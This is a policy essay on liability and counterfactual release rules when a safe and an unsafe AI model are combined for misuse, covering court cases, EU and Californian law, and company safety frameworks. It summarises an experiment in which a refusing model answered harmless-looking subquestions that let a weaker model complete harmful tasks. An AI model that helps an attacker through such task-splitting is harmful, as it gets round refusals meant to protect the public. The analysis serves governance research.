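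The family met the first two requirements but not the third. The companies offered their services to everyone, gave ISIS no special treatment and had no known connection to the nightclub attack. Their main failing was not doing enough to remove ISIS, and the court found no duty to cut off customers who used a service for illegal purposes. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the court as "leery" of imposing liability for mere inaction.

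In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico's government accused seven American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failing to control how dealers sold their guns, and designing and marketing guns to appeal to cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales and this led to the harm. Mexico tried to use this exception by arguing that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales.

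The U.S. Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. An ordinary merchant is not an accomplice just because she knows that some of her customers will misuse what they buy. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with, or named the dealers at fault. The manufacturers did not sell directly to dealers, and had merely failed to police them. The guns whose design and marketing appealed to cartels were also legal and popular with ordinary buyers.

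The court contrasted these facts with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times the usual amount. The pharmacy had offered him discounts, pressed him to buy more and kept selling to him after law enforcement warned it. It was guilty because it had joined in his illegal business.

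A developer that publishes a safe model's weights is in a very different position from the pharmacy. Publishing the weights is a deliberate act, unlike failing to remove a post, but the developer offers them to everyone on the same terms and may never learn who the attacker is. A closed model's developer knows more about its customers. If it realised that one of them was dividing up an attack and offered that customer extra capacity to finish it, its position might start to resemble the pharmacy's.

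The unsafe model's developer probably wouldn't face this kind of liability either, however careless it had been. Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less, and knowing that some users are criminals does not make a developer their accomplice. The outcome would be different if the developer had built the model for criminals and sold it to them as a hacking tool.

Liability for aiding and abetting therefore depends on what the developers knew and intended, and hardly distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one. A victim who cannot prove that either developer was an accomplice may still be able to prove negligence. Mexico had to rely on the exception because of the law protecting gun makers, which would not protect an AI developer. Both rulings also interpreted particular federal laws, and state courts may view aiding and abetting differently in other cases.

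### When there are more causes than the harm needed

GovAI's brief on competitors raises the further problem of proving causation when several companies contributed to the same harm. It gives the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines during his career, where exposure in any two would be enough to give him mesothelioma. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill even without its mine, because of his exposure in the other four.

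When several companies fail to protect someone and no single company's precautions would have prevented the harm, a strict but-for test of causation would make none of them liable. Some courts make an exception in such cases and hold them all liable. GovAI suggests that the same could happen to AI companies that lower their safeguards because their competitors have, for instance if several models contributed to sexual images of the same person. It presents this as a real risk in principle, without a full legal analysis.

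The analogy does not fit complementary models well. No single mine was enough to make the man ill, but he had three more exposures than it took, so he would still have fallen ill with one fewer. When an attacker needs both a safe and an unsafe model and can replace neither, removing either one would prevent the harm. Each model is therefore a but-for cause, and the victim does not need an exception to the but-for test.

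The analogy is more useful when there are several interchangeable safe models, but it is still imperfect. All five mines exposed the man to asbestos, while an attacker may use only one of five capable models, in which case the developers of the other four contributed nothing to the attack. The fifth developer might argue that its model made no difference because the attacker would have used another, but courts are generally unsympathetic to such arguments. For example, someone who poisons a person is still guilty of murder even if someone else was waiting to shoot the victim.

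If the attacker ran everything on his own computer, the victim may not be able to find out which model he used. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had fired in the same direction and one had hit a third man in the eye. Because the injured man couldn't tell whose shot had hit him, the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, and all five mining companies had failed to protect their worker. These exceptions help a victim who can't prove causation, but not against a developer that took reasonable care.

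GovAI also points out that a company weakens its legal position if it recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later loosens them to match a competitor, because it can no longer say that the risk was unforeseeable. A developer is in a similar position if it tests its model together with an unsafe one, finds a serious danger and releases the model unchanged. This adds to developers' incentive not to look for misuse.

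### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union is about to replace its rules on defective products with Directive 2024/2853, which explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property and data. A company could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in to its network.

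Many open-weight models may fall outside the directive, which exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the victim can claim against the manufacturer but not against the software's original developer. A volunteer group that publishes a model would probably benefit from the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its other services. It is also unclear whether it covers a model whose licence restricts its use, or whose developer keeps the training data and code private, because such a model may not count as open-source.

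If the directive applies, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how other products that people are likely to use with it could foreseeably affect it.

This last provision applies to combinations of products, but only to their effects on the product alleged to be defective. It would cover a heart monitor that fails when a patient connects it to a popular phone app. When an attacker passes a safe model's answers to an unsafe one, the safe model doesn't change but the unsafe one becomes more dangerous, so the provision better fits a claim against the unsafe model's developer. To win against the safe model's developer, the victim would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to answer harmless-looking questions, which they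 plainly are not.

The directive is much stricter once a victim has proved a defect. A company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so a developer would owe just as much despite the attacker's crime. If both models were defective and both defects caused the damage, the victim could recover the whole amount from either developer. The one that paid could then try to recover some of it from the other under national law. That might be hopeless if the other was bankrupt or anonymous, just as it was hopeless for the veterans' families in *DeVries* to seek compensation from the asbestos makers.

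Courts assess a product's safety as of the date it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the date that control ended. For an open-weight model, that is probably the date the weights were released. A closed model stays under its developer's control, so the developer may be liable for dangers that appear later, including a new unsafe model that complements its own.

The EU AI Act regulates developers directly but does not decide who compensates a victim. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The act's exemptions for open-source models do not remove this duty. Its voluntary code of practice lists a model's access to other AI models and its interactions with them among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer that signed the code would therefore find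 it hard to argue that it need not consider how its model might be combined with others. But the code does not specify how much of the resulting risk to attribute to each model.

### What "materially contribute" could mean

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to an answer. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would have excluded harm caused by one developer's model combined with other software, including other models, if that model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause the harm.

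SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has a similar exclusion. The law makes large developers publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", which implies that it does count if the model did. This test affects which risks developers have to plan for. California's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that break the law, but SB 53 does not make them compensate victims.

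SB 53 does not define the phrase. The attack and the models in the flawed-code experiment fall far below the law's thresholds, but the results illustrate how much the definition matters. The table shows how four possible readings apply to the help that Claude 3 Opus gave Llama 2 70B.

| Reading of "materially contribute" | Result for Opus | Did it contribute materially? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would not have happened without the model | About 92% of the pair's successes depended on Opus | Yes |
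| The model made the harm much more likely | The success rate rose from 3.3% to 42.7% | Yes |
| The model did much more than the next-best model would have | Claude 3 Haiku would have raised the rate to 39.0% | Barely |
| The model supplied something harmful in itself | Opus answered only harmless-looking questions | No |

The last reading would leave out most of what makes combinations dangerous, because a capable model's contribution nearly always looks harmless. The third would let each developer use the existence of other developers' models as an excuse. SB 53 gives some reason to reject the third reading. The law separately excludes information that a model provides, but only if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). The legislature would have had little reason to add those words if the existence of a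 rival model were enough of an excuse.

But if being necessary were enough, the law would cover unimportant help, such as translating one page of a manual for an attacker who has no dictionary. The second reading avoids this and fits the ordinary meaning of "material", which is a matter of degree. English law, for comparison, sets a low threshold. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker inhaled silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held that this source had materially contributed to his disease because its share of the dust was more than trivial. A Californian court would not have to follow that decision, and might well require a larger contribution when the source is a model with so many other uses.

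The wording of the two Californian texts also differs slightly. SB 1047 focused on whether the model had made other software more capable of harm, as a safe model does for a weak unsafe one. SB 53 concerns the model's contribution to the harm itself. That could make it easier for a developer to argue that its model supplied only general knowledge, and that the unsafe model or the attacker made it dangerous.

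New York's legislature tried another approach in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. This version had no clause about combined software, but it did address harm inflicted by a person. Such harm would count as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through better design, security or safety procedures. The last condition would help the developer of a safe model whose contribution looked innocent, since the developer may have had no reasonable way to withhold that contribution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording shows how a legislature might handle the problem, not what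 New York's current rules are.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama 2 70B took less than a hundredth of that. When a very large safe model complements a small unsafe one, the law may therefore require the safe model's developer to plan for the combination and require nothing of the other developer, which its drafters may not have intended.

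## How do counterfactual release rules work today?

Under SB 53, large developers write their own plans for managing catastrophic risks. Many had already published voluntary plans, usually called safety frameworks. Some of these include a counterfactual rule, under which the developer judges a release by what would happen without it. In October 2025 GovAI counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk their models would add beyond that from competitors' models.

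### From baseline to decision

To apply a counterfactual rule, a developer chooses a baseline world B and estimates the risk of harm in it, R(B). It then estimates the risk in the same world with its model m added, R(B + m). If L is the largest increase it will accept, it may release the model when

R(B + m) − R(B) ≤ L.

Developers rarely have numbers to put into this formula. The Frontier Model Forum describes estimates of risk from advanced AI as mostly qualitative, and companies express L in words such as "meaningful", "small" or "material". The estimates also depend on which misuses a developer thinks of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A developer that never considers pairing its model with another will leave that risk out of R(B + m), whatever baseline it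 chooses.

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. It compares what would happen if it released the model with strong safeguards to what would happen with weaker ones.

Each of the usual baselines has a weakness:

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What the model adds to books, search engines and human help | It counts help that people can already get from other models |
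| AI of an earlier date, such as 2023 | What the model adds to older AI | It resembles the real world less each year |
| The developer's previous model | What the upgrade adds | A developer can split a large upgrade into several small ones |
| Rivals' current models | What the model adds to what people can already use | One careless rival can raise the baseline for everyone |

Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed pre-AI baseline, for instance the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

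Suppose the chance of some attack is 1% a year, each new model raises it by half a percentage point, and developers may add no more than one point. If they measure against a fixed baseline, the first two models pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total increase to 1.5 points. If they measure against the latest models, every release passes, and after ten releases the chance of an attack is 6% a year.

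Open weights make such increases harder to reverse, because an open-weight model stays in the baseline. A closed rival, by contrast, may strengthen its safeguards or withdraw its model, and other developers then lose their reason for being less strict.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer following a typical framework first asks whether a model's abilities are dangerous enough to cross a capability threshold. If so, the developer asks whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to release. A comparison with other models can affect either answer.

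At OpenAI it affects the safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk, which applies if another developer's model reaches OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
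- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI can easily meet the last condition when the other model has open weights, because almost any closed model with some monitoring would be more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI introduced it.

OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the framework by then. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a replacement. Constantin also puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%,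 which suggests how much computing a company could save by matching a less careful rival.

OpenAI relies on a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic has changed its rule more often. Under its first policy, from September 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

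The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make the case for regulation to the US government.

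Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet.

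Anthropic may still proceed partly because its rivals create similar risks, but it must explain itself in more detail. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on such an argument, it has to publish:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing; and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

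If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

Anthropic's new policy includes promises that depend on its competitors. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. A model counts as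 "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was automating AI research. A model could help people make biological weapons long before it meets this definition.

The rewrite weakened the policy in one respect and strengthened it in another. Anthropic dropped its general promise to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever others did. But for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, it now promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, without the previous version's exception for when a rival is less careful.

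Anthropic also keeps an older baseline for one capability threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if the model lets a well-resourced team do what would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's new release cannot change whether a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic can therefore use the older baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a more recent one to help justify going ahead with it.

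### The other companies' tests

GovAI recorded these tests in October 2025, and the companies may have revised them since:

| Company and date of framework | What the company compares the model with | What depends on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How strongly Google secures the model |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
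| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a capability that Microsoft tracks, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks |

Google DeepMind's previous version, from February 2025, went further and said that the company's adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Google removed that line in September but still said some safeguards had much less social value if only some developers used them. It also allowed itself to adjust security levels if the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweighed the risks.

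Meta's test is the closest to the but-for test in law. A model meets it if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. Read literally, the test covers a safe model that supplies a skill an attacker needs and can't get elsewhere. But if two companies release equally useful models, each can say the scenario would have occurred without its model. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

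Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below the critical threshold, which may lead it to use weaker safeguards. Other companies that count Meta's models in their baselines could then relax their own safeguards.

Amazon's wording leaves open whether "existing tools" include other companies' models. If they do, Amazon's baseline changes with each model release, much as Microsoft's does. Otherwise, it stays close to what people could do without AI.

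European rules do not settle which comparisons are acceptable. GovAI reads the EU's code of practice as allowing developers to consider open models when they decide on security, but finds it less clear whether they can do so for safeguards against other risks.

### What a company would have to verify

A company that wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards must verify that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. GovAI thinks each of these would be difficult to verify.

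Companies find it hard to judge the capabilities of their own models, and harder to judge a rival's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. What a rival publishes about its model may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have occasionally collaborated on evaluations, which could help. Without reliable evidence, a company might overestimate how dangerous a rival's model is and lower its own safeguards without good reason.

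It could also underestimate the rival's safeguards. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders cannot identify them all by watching how a model behaves. Two companies may get equally good results with different methods. GovAI adds that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

Both tasks are easier when the rival's model has open weights, because anyone can download it and test how easily its refusals can be removed. The company can then be more confident that a capable, poorly protected model exists. The main difficulty is working out how much risk its own weaker safeguards would add.

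Whether another risky model adds to the danger depends on the kind of harm. Accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models, so a second such model raises the total even if it is no worse than the first. The chance of losing control of an AI system may also grow with each model. In GovAI's example, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and adding another could double that chance. The models might also make each other's behaviour worse. For deliberate misuse, it is more plausible that the risk will stay the same, because an attacker who already has what he needs may gain nothing from another source.

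Even then, the company making the judgment has a financial interest in the answer. GovAI warns that competitive pressure could strengthen any tendency the company has to overrate its own safeguards or underrate a rival's.

### When matching a rival leaves misuse unchanged

GovAI identifies three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

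One assumption is that attackers know about the rival's poorly protected model. GovAI calls this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. An attacker might try a famous model first and give up when it refuses. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards, that attacker gets help he would not have found elsewhere.

Attackers must also be able to switch to the rival's model easily. GovAI questions this assumption too. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can require more computing power and technical work. Attackers who already use the first company's model may also prefer to stay with it.

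The remaining condition is that the models are not complements. GovAI considers this unlikely and cites the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Two models can be equally capable overall and still be good at different things.

The first two problems may resolve over time. As news about the rival's model spreads and running it becomes cheaper, more attackers will be able to use it, and another company's safeguards will protect less. But publicity and cheaper hardware won't stop two models from complementing each other, and may even make combinations more common.

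GovAI's condition concerns two models with weak safeguards, but in the experiments the capable model still refused harmful requests and contributed to misuse anyway. A company could therefore increase the risk of misuse without weakening any safeguard. OpenAI's reference to overall risk is broad enough to include this effect, and Meta's test would cover some cases, but none of the six companies' clauses mentions it.

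### The case for measuring marginal risk

GovAI objects to using rivals' models as the baseline, but it considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data to calculate a model's absolute risk. It is easier to find out whether people with the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it.

Considering marginal risk can also prevent pointless restrictions. If attackers can already get the same help from a model that nobody can withdraw, withholding a new one may deprive its users of a great deal and protect almost no one. The same argument applies to expensive safeguards that attackers can avoid by switching models.

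A fixed standard has problems too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it could hold back the developers who follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that without industry-wide standards, developers may be unable to maintain it. A fixed baseline can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. One from 2023, for example, would not reflect new defences against cyberattacks or new information that attackers could find online.

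### Risk creep and excuses

The Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which risk builds up as the baseline moves. GovAI describes two ways safety standards could slip. Companies might relax their safeguards gradually, with each change looking harmless. Or one company might abandon its safeguards and quickly lead the rest to do the same, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

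Assessing marginal risk can also miss much of an existing danger. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 87.5%. If any one developer were absent, it would be 75%, so each adds only 12.5 percentage points. Their contributions sum to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points that no developer counts as its own.

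Real developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. If one developer's method turns out to be unsafe, the others' may be too. This can make each developer's marginal contribution even smaller, because the others would probably have caused the disaster anyway, but it doesn't make the public any safer.

Critics also object that other developers' carelessness does not justify a company's own. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does use a comparative principle, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Biosecurity is a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may regard the added risk from one more as fairly low, but those laboratories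 are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

Some defenders of AI companies reply that this misses the real reason for the companies' work. A company might believe that its presence makes a good outcome more likely, for instance because it does safety research that its rivals would not do. That argument, which is about benefits as well as risks, could justify a release that adds a substantial risk, but not letting every company use the same rule, since they can't all be more careful than the rest.

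Critics usually object to that shared rule. Each developer takes the others' behaviour as given, although all of them might prefer that everyone be more careful. If so, a rule based on rivals' models discourages the agreement that would make them all better off. Anthropic tries to address this problem by promising to match careful competitors, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its promises apply.

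The dispute is partly about when a developer should decide how much risk is acceptable. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its risk criteria at the planning stage, measures the risk against them and reduces it until it meets them. A developer with a post-AI baseline has no fixed criterion, because the total risk it accepts depends on what other companies have released. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that new safety practices in AI may undermine established risk management.

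### Proposals for a better rule

The Frontier Model Forum mentions a possible compromise in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those common in the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to make the comparison. This could prevent one careless company from lowering other companies' standards, depending on how the common standard is defined. It would not stop the total risk from growing as models became more numerous or capable.

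In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest to carry out because, although a developer can measure its own model, somebody also has to track the combined risk and decide who must cut back when it gets too high. GovAI thinks a gradual rise in risk is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors the combined risk.

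## How should a counterfactual rule count models that are used together?

None of the companies' clauses mentions safe models that become dangerous when combined, so a developer applying a clause has to decide which other models to count. That decision can determine who may release a model and how much risk results, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1% a year with neither of two models. It stays at 1% with only the safe model, rises to 2% with only the unsafe one, and reaches 10% with both. A release may add at most 2 percentage points. Both models have open weights, so nobody can withdraw them. A developer could measure the added risk in several ways:

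- **(a) Stand-alone rule:** compare a world with only this model to a world with neither.
- **(b) Existing-models rule:** count every model that is already public.
- **(c) Clean-baseline rule:** count the models that are already public, except those whose release broke the rule.
- **(d) Joint limit:** allow all the models together to add no more than 2 points.

Developers apply something like the stand-alone rule when they test a model by itself. The existing-models rule uses what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a post-AI baseline, and OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. The clean-baseline rule and the joint limit are hypothetical, and neither appears in the clauses GovAI examined from six companies.

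| Rule | Released first | Who may release | Total risk if both developers comply | If the other developer releases anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stand-alone | Either | Both | 10% | Does not arise |
| (b) Existing models | Safe model | Safe model only | 1% | 10%, and the unsafe model's developer broke the rule |
| (b) Existing models | Unsafe model | Unsafe model only | 2% | 10%, and the safe model's developer broke the rule |
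| (c) Clean baseline | Safe model | Safe model only | 1% | 10%, and the unsafe model's developer broke the rule |
| (c) Clean baseline | Unsafe model | Unsafe model only | 2% | 10%, and the safe model's developer broke the rule |
| (d) Joint limit | Either | Whichever one an allocator chooses | 1% or 2% | 10%, and whoever released without approval broke the rule |

### Judging each model alone

Under the stand-alone rule, the safe model adds nothing and the unsafe one adds one percentage point. Both developers comply, yet the chance of an attack rises tenfold. The rule is simple and treats both developers alike regardless of who releases first, but it doesn't count eight of the nine points that the two releases add.

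Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Like that goal, the stand-alone rule does not cover harm that takes two failures.

Lowering the limit would help only by accident. The safe model would pass at any limit, but at half a point the unsafe model would fail and the total would stay at 1%. The rule would also block many weak models that nobody would ever combine.

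Tse and colleagues suggest that developers adjust their checks to how a model compares with the best closed models. Open models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This saves effort when a model's own capability determines how dangerous it is. But the unsafe model in the example could be far less capable than the best closed models, and so get the lightest checks, yet still add nine points if it came out after the safe one.

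### Counting the models already public

The existing-models rule measures what a release would change. If the unsafe model is already public, the rule forbids releasing the safe one, because that would raise the chance of an attack from 2% to 10%. If the safe model is already public, the rule forbids releasing the unsafe one, because that would raise the chance by nine percentage points.

The total stays low in either case, but the safe model's developer may be unable to release it because of someone else's model. The argument for excusing that developer was meant to rule out this veto. The unsafe model needs to add only one point on its own to block a far more useful model.

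A rule that depends on release order also creates bad incentives. An unsafe model could come out while a developer spends another six months testing a safe one, so the developer has a reason to hurry. A company could even block a competitor by releasing a weak model without refusals, although that purpose would be hard to prove.

The rule fails altogether if the two developers assess their models at the same time. Neither model is public yet, so each developer finds its own model adds no more than one point. They release on the same day and the total reaches 10%. Evaluations take time, so such overlaps are likely when many companies release models. The developers could avoid this by registering their plans in advance, but someone would then have to decide who goes first.

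A single breach can also make later releases permissible. If the safe model's developer ignores the rule, the total rises to 10%. A rival can then release an equivalent safe model without breaking the rule, because it adds no further danger.

Even when everyone complies, the total can grow by up to two points with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that it can be useful to compare a new language model with others already available, but not as the only comparison. It calls comparing each open-weight release with earlier ones a "slippery slope", because nobody can withdraw open-weight models once they are released.

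### Leaving rule-breakers out of the baseline

The clean-baseline rule is meant to protect careful developers from careless ones, but in the original example it gives the same results as the existing-models rule. An unsafe model that comes first adds only one point, so its release complies and the model stays in the baseline. The safe model then fails to comply. The clean-baseline rule would protect its developer only if the unsafe release had broken the rule.

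Suppose instead that the unsafe model would raise the chance of an attack to 4% by itself. The model fails under either rule because it adds three percentage points, but its developer releases it anyway. The table shows how the two rules would treat the next release.

| Next release | Existing-models rule | Clean-baseline rule | Total risk if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe model | Adds 6 points and fails | Adds nothing and passes | 10% |
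| Another unsafe model, equivalent to the first | Adds nothing and passes | Adds 3 points and fails | 4% |

The clean-baseline rule is fairer in both cases because it would stop the least responsible developer from setting the standard for everyone. Under this rule, one developer's breach does not block a careful developer's release or excuse a careless developer's.

But the rule allows the safe model, which adds six percentage points of real risk, and forbids a second unsafe model, which adds none, because it measures risk as if the first unsafe model were not available. There may still be good reasons to forbid the second unsafe model. Forbidding it keeps the rule credible, and could reduce risk if the first model is closed, since its developer might withdraw it. Allowing the safe model is harder to defend when the harm is grave, since the potential victims face a 10% chance of an attack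 whoever is at fault.

Someone would also have to decide whether each earlier release broke the rule. In the original example, the unsafe model added only one point, but a critic might still say its developer was careless, perhaps because it skipped a test or left out refusals. If the rule counted that carelessness as a breach, it would protect the safe model's developer in that example too. But the rule would then depend on a standard of reasonable care as well as on added risk, and developers have not agreed on such a standard.

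The clean-baseline rule may be more useful for deciding who should be held responsible for an increase in risk than for deciding whether to allow the increase. A regulator could forbid the release of the safe model because of the actual danger, and hold the rule-breaker responsible for what the careful developer and the public lose as a result.

### Limiting the total

A joint limit of two percentage points would keep the total at or below 3%, so either model could be released, but not both. A fixed baseline works as a joint limit if developers count everything released since the baseline date, and as the stand-alone rule if each counts only its own model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* comes close to recommending a limit on the total when it says developers should prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

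A limit on the total avoids a problem with adding up marginal contributions. In the example, removing the safe model would lower the risk by eight points and removing the unsafe one would lower it by nine. These add up to 17 points, although the two models together added only nine. When any one of several developers could cause the same disaster, their separate contributions instead add up to less than the total.

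The joint limit does not determine which model to allow. If an allocator approves models in the order they arrive, the results in the example match those of the existing-models rule. Over time, though, the joint limit is stricter, because later developers cannot each add another two points.

An allocator could instead choose the more useful model. That would probably be the safe one, and choosing it would also keep the total at 1% rather than 2%. But the allocator would have to decide before anyone released the unsafe model. If the safe model did not exist yet, the allocator might have to block an unsafe model that adds only one percentage point, to leave room for a more useful one. The unsafe model's developer would understandably object to losing a release to a hypothetical model.

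Dividing the limit between the developers does not work well either. Shapley shares would assign four points of the increase to the safe model and five to the unsafe one. Each share exceeds the whole limit, so applying the limit to each would block both models, even though either could be released safely on its own.

Tradable permits have a similar weakness. Governments can limit pollution by letting factories trade permits because the tonnes each factory emits can be added together, but the risks from complementary models cannot be added this way. A permit for the safe model might seem to add no risk until someone else bought one for the unsafe model.

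The allocator might avoid the choice by paying for better defences. If these reduced the chance of an attack with both models from 10% to 3%, both models could be released. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues include resilience in their method for setting thresholds, so a model with the same capabilities might be acceptable in one society but not in another. One of their examples of a defence is requiring DNA suppliers to check the sequences customers order.

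It is unclear who would pay for this. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies invest too little in protecting the wider system because a few bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. He proposes shared procedures, advance commitments and permanent forums for coordination, drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. These are meant for responding when prevention fails, so they would not by themselves give anyone authority to divide up a joint limit. A body with that authority would also need power over developers in other countries, or the limit would restrict only those who chose to obey it.

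### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In its February framework, Meta (2025) said it would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" certain steps towards a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised the phrase for being unclear and for narrowing the company's thresholds.

Suppose both models in the example are public and the attack is serious enough for Meta's framework to apply. The chance of an attack would fall to 2% without the safe model and to 1% without the unsafe one. Nearly all the added risk depends on both models, so both are essential and could reach Meta's critical threshold.

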